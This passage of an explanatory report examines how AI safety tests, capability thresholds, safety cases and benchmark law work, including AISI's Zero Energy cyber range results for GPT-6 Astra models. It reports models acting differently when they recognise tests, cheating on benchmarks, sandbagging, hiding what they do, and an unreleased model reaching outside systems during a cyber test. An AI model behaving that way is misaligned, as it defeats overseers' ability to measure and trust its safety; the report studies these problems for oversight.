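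Models also show awareness of being tested on their own. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 20% of the time early in training and 80% later. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits and found that 43% of transcripts showed awareness of a test that seemed to affect a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

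Recognition doesn't always make a model look safer:

- When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the model sometimes took more harmful actions, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).
- In a quick experiment on one task, peralice (2026) found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7% (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, 57% against 53%.
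- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description and a wrong one had opposite effects.
- Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

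The OpenAI result suggests that what a model infers about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises the test. A model that wrongly infers that the goal is to finish the job by any means might ignore a warning it would obey in real use. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

Testers have sometimes decided not to rely on a result. Anthropic declined to publish full results from a suite about blackmail and other crimes because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often recognised the scenarios, according to the company's report on the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another model's alignment for the same reason.

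Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is probably the most direct check, though usually only the company that runs a model has the data. Another approach is to alter the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used this approach to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. However, they knew what to look for because they had created the hidden behaviour themselves.

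### Could a proof replace testing?

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, including those no tester would think of. But Majumdar argues that no procedure for certifying general intelligence can be both sound (never approving a system that lacks it) and complete (approving every system that has it). The argument relies on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

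For any program P, we can build an agent that first runs P to the end and then behaves exactly like some generally intelligent agent. If P eventually stops, the new agent is generally intelligent. If P runs forever, the agent never does anything, so it isn't. A certifier that was right about every agent could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The same reasoning applies to safety, if "safe" describes behaviour and some agents are safe and others aren't.

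Majumdar's version has a gap because it considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget of computing time and other resources, while Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever. With a fixed budget and finitely many tasks, a certifier could in principle run any agent on every task and stop it when the budget ran out. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though the process would be hopelessly slow.

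Majumdar also claims that no finite sample of tasks can settle whether a system is general under every task distribution. To prove this, Majumdar compares a distribution with no failures to one in which failures slightly exceed the tolerated share. Testers can usually tell these two apart. If the tolerated share is 1%, then by the rule of three, 300 draws from the second distribution have about a 95% chance of including a failure. The claim holds only when a system's failure rate is so close to the tolerated share that the sample can't show whether it is above or below.

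Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a single procedure that works for all systems. Someone can still prove that a particular system has a precisely stated property. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a small program that rejects any payment over $100. An engineer can prove that the program never lets a larger payment through, without knowing how the model works. A certifier can also approve only the systems it can prove safe and reject all others, including some that are safe, which makes it sound but not complete.

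It is much harder to state precisely what people want from an open-ended system. An agent could get around the $100 limit by making two payments of $60, so the engineer would have to add a limit on total payments. A rule against helping anyone cause harm has no such simple form. The same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner, and several harmless answers may add up to a dangerous one. A proof would need a formal definition of harm that covered these cases, and a model of how people would use the answers.

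Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem about proofs in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may leave out something that matters. They also warned that proofs can contain errors, but thought better techniques could greatly reduce such errors.

### Do safety benchmarks measure more than capability?

Even if a safety score is accurate, it may mostly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and proposed that safety research focus on goals that can be separated from capability.

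A safety benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability may still measure something besides capability. Developers may have improved capability and safety at the same time, in which case even a perfect measure of safety would correlate with capability. Some kinds of safety also depend on capability, since an agent that misreads an instruction may delete the wrong files. Comparing models of similar capability, or one model before and after safety training, would be a better test of what the benchmark measures. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, because scores that are mostly noise would also correlate weakly with capability.

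Later evidence suggests that some safety benchmarks do add information. StrongReject, a refusal test, did so in Shi and colleagues' small study of agent benchmarks. Ren also led the work on MASK, a 2025 benchmark that aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy, so that a model doesn't appear more honest just because it knows more.

More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, which could raise or lower their safety scores without any change in how they treat users. Their mistakes may also be more dangerous. A model that refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a cyberattack is safer than an equally skilled model that refuses 99%, but it may be more dangerous than a weak model that never refuses and couldn't carry out the attack.

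## How do developers and governments use test suites in safety decisions?

Developers and governments use test suites to find out whether a system can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks. If it can, the developer may have to add safeguards or delay release. If it seems unable to, the developer can argue that it is safe to release without added safeguards. Completing a dangerous task shows that the system can do it, but failing may only mean that the system had the wrong tools or too little time.

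### What success and failure show

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a system's success on a test as a lower bound on its capabilities. They argue that tests can't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation, the process of drawing out a system's capabilities, has found all of them.

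On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which elicitation made a bigger difference on some agent tasks than switching to another version of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets but only one simple scaffold, and it describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

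A failure is still informative if the test was good. Let q be the chance, before the test, that a model has some ability, and e the chance that the test reveals the ability if it exists. After a failure, the chance that the model has it is

q(1 − e) / (1 − qe)

Suppose there is a 50% chance (q) that a model has a capability. If the model fails a test that has a 95% chance (e) of detecting the capability when it is present, q falls to about 5%. If e is only 50%, q falls only to 33%. Repeating the test helps if the model failed by bad luck, but not if the scaffold caused the failure. If there is a 20% chance that the scaffold makes success impossible, no number of failed runs can lower q from 50% to below about 17%.

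Successes need checking too, since a grader may accept a wrong result or the model may find a way around the hard part of the task. Testers can look for these problems in the record of the run, but they can't tell from a failed run what the model would have achieved with a better scaffold.

Barnett and Thiergart think it is possible in principle to rule out misuse, because testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Developers can give testers an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, but this advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. Being better than human attackers isn't enough to rule out a system acting against people's wishes on its own. The system might use abilities that no tester found, or it might deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging.

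### Capability thresholds

Leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they will respond if a model becomes dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of these frameworks consist of if-then commitments to respond in a particular way when a model reaches a capability threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

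A developer can rate a model above a threshold by pointing to something it did in a test, but a rating below the threshold has to rely on what the model failed to do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical for cyberattacks, so the stricter rules for Critical models did not apply. That rating was sound only if the tests had drawn out what the model could do.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While Astra was in development, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level. After more tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026. It had never given a model that rating before. Several developers had made similar announcements about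 other thresholds in 2025.

Weak tests are a reason for more caution when a rule applies whenever a developer can't rule out a capability. If the rule applies only after a model has succeeded, weak tests keep the model below the threshold, so the developer benefits from not trying very hard to find the capability. The first rule can delay useful models that would have done no harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that many cyber abilities also help defenders.

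The choice of test also matters. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If OpenAI had defined Critical as solving an Elite challenge, GPT-6 Astra would have stayed below the threshold. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to model performance, since GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

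Frameworks also rely on warning signs appearing early enough for a developer to act. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show they will, because a milder ability and a dangerous one may emerge together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges of increasing difficulty, and its results give some idea of how long the warning period can last. In spring 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. About seven months later, another model completed a much harder range in every attempt.

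Thresholds are company policy, and companies can change them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. Some thresholds are also imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, evidently Anthropic's, that lists capabilities for which the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present".

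### The UK's hardest simulated network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results for its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for models to find.

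Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. AISI told it to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account, which would give it control of the division's Windows machines, and gave it no further guidance. The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

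| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack might be:

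- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- Some Windows protections for passwords were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- A mistake in the router's settings let a model fake connections from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

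The result shows that both models can take over this network under these conditions without human help. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this range. But all 12 runs attacked the same network. Even if AISI had picked it at random from all hardened networks, one success on one network would show only that the model can beat at least 5% of them, at the same level of confidence. To learn more about other networks, AISI needs to test the models on more ranges instead of repeating runs on this one.

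The router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test does not show that they could have broken in from outside. Real networks have mistakes too, so exploiting one is a relevant skill, but the models might have done worse without this one. The test also does not show that they could beat a security team, or that members of the public could get them to try.

Other differences may have made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no staff to trick and none of the neglected old systems found in many companies. AISI also notes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

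GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than the other models' success. The model might have done better with another scaffold, and even a model that can't beat Zero Energy might get into a real company by sending its staff deceptive emails.

According to Constantin, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the rating's condition about new attacks on a hardened target better than the one about flaws in many real-world systems, which a single simulated network can't test. OpenAI had published both ratings before the report came out, so the report is an outside check on the company's judgment.

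### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a test score, it has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. An invented safety case for releasing a model might include these claims about cyberattacks:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a serious attack | It fails on cyber ranges | Testers drew out its full ability, and the ranges resemble real targets |
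| The model refuses to help attackers | Red teams rarely get it to help | Real attackers are no better than the red teams |
| Monitoring catches any misuse that remains | Staff detect most simulated misuse | Real misuse looks like the simulations |

OpenAI can't claim that Astra is unable to carry out a serious attack, so its safety case has to rely on refusals, monitoring and other controls. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which may stop some attackers before they have ten tries.

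How much confidence a safety case deserves depends on how its claims fit together. If an argument needs five assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, all five hold only 59% of the time, assuming they are independent. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent harm and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, again assuming independence. But if there is a 2% chance of something that defeats all three, such as a model that hides what it is doing, the combined failure rate is at least 2%.

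In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life, including sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, behaviour tests and close monitoring while only staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and unintended behaviour after release. OpenAI can cite these protections as well as test scores when it argues that a model is safe, but a company that reviews its own argument has an interest in accepting it.

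Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. For tests of existing models, they list three:

- The testers have considered every important way the system could cause harm.
- A system that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task either.
- The testers have drawn out the system's abilities well enough.

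Zero Energy illustrates the second assumption. A model that can attack a company by deceiving its staff doesn't need the skills tested on the range, so failing there wouldn't show that it is harmless. Using tests to predict what future models can do requires more assumptions, such as that milder abilities appear first and that developers track everything that makes models more capable.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think regulators should halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also think many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rule might stop much of the work on leading models. People are probably more likely to accept that if they think the danger is catastrophic than if they think it is modest. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions is useful either way, because it shows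 outsiders which parts of the argument to check.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would prepare a "Validity Case". The evidence required would depend on how severe an error would be, whether people could reverse it and what the alternatives are. The developer would supply evidence of a system's abilities and limits, and a hospital or bank using the system would have to show that this evidence applies to its own patients or customers. The proposal leaves more to the assessor's judgment, so two assessors may reach different decisions on the same evidence.

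### Benchmarks in law

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the main places where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks.

| Provision | Use of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Article 51(1) and Annex XIII | Helping to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
| Article 15(2) | Measuring the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems |
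| Article 58(2) | Developing tests in sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision |

None of these provisions names a particular benchmark or sets a pass mark. As passed in 2024, the Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can check that count without testing the model, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

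The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its rules for high-risk systems apply later. A voluntary Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duties for general-purpose models. Early drafts listed benchmarks as one way to assess risk. The final code also asks developers of models with systemic risk to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities during tests. Both measures address the main weakness of a failed test, which is that the model may have the ability anyway, though what counts as state of the art will keep changing.

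OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices match the Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models that only its staff use. California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests.

US federal guidance on testing is voluntary. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document their test sets and metrics and to state how far the results generalise. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Bills in Congress that would have the government evaluate leading models were still proposals in early December. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capability,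 and has backed four California bills, including one to set up a system of independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors.

### Should a fixed public suite certify safety?

A government could go further and require every system to pass the same published suite. That would make results comparable. Developers would know the standard in advance, small companies could test themselves before applying, and a regulator could defend a refusal in court by pointing to a score. A safety case is harder to enforce because a developer can argue over how much each piece of evidence should count.

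The main objection is that developers will fit their systems to the suite. They can train on the public tasks if a licence requires a high safety score, or use a weak scaffold or a small budget if a high capability score would bring extra duties. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the model might have failed an official test with a limit of ten million. A regulatory threshold based on perplexity could also give developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is.

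A public suite can also give false assurance even when nobody cheats. It may become outdated before lawmakers can amend it, and it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of such problems, including the possibility that people program models to underperform on tests. They searched by following citations from the work of Raji and colleagues and kept only studies mainly about benchmark flaws, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

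A public test suite is more useful for rejecting systems than for approving them. If a system gives out instructions for a weapon during the test, it is unsafe even if its developer trained it on every task, whereas a system that passes may only have learned the test. Regulators could therefore make passing a public suite a minimum requirement and ask for other evidence before approving a system.

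Private tasks are one source of such evidence, but a company that fails them will want to know why, and a court may want to see them. An independent auditor could then inspect the disputed tasks.

Outside testers can provide more evidence if they get enough access. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with its safeguards off, which an ordinary customer couldn't have done. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but OpenAI still runs it, so a government that relied on the findings might want to choose the testers itself. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends independent assessment if the consequences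 are severe, the assumptions are contested or the developer's incentives threaten a credible review. All three conditions seem to apply to a model with Critical cyber abilities.

Monitoring after release shows how people use a system, including in ways no tester thought of. But it may reveal a problem only after someone has caused harm, and a developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers. Monitoring also doesn't replace further testing, because an old model can become more dangerous when someone builds a better scaffold for it, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Regulators could require developers to retest released models whenever elicitation methods improve substantially.
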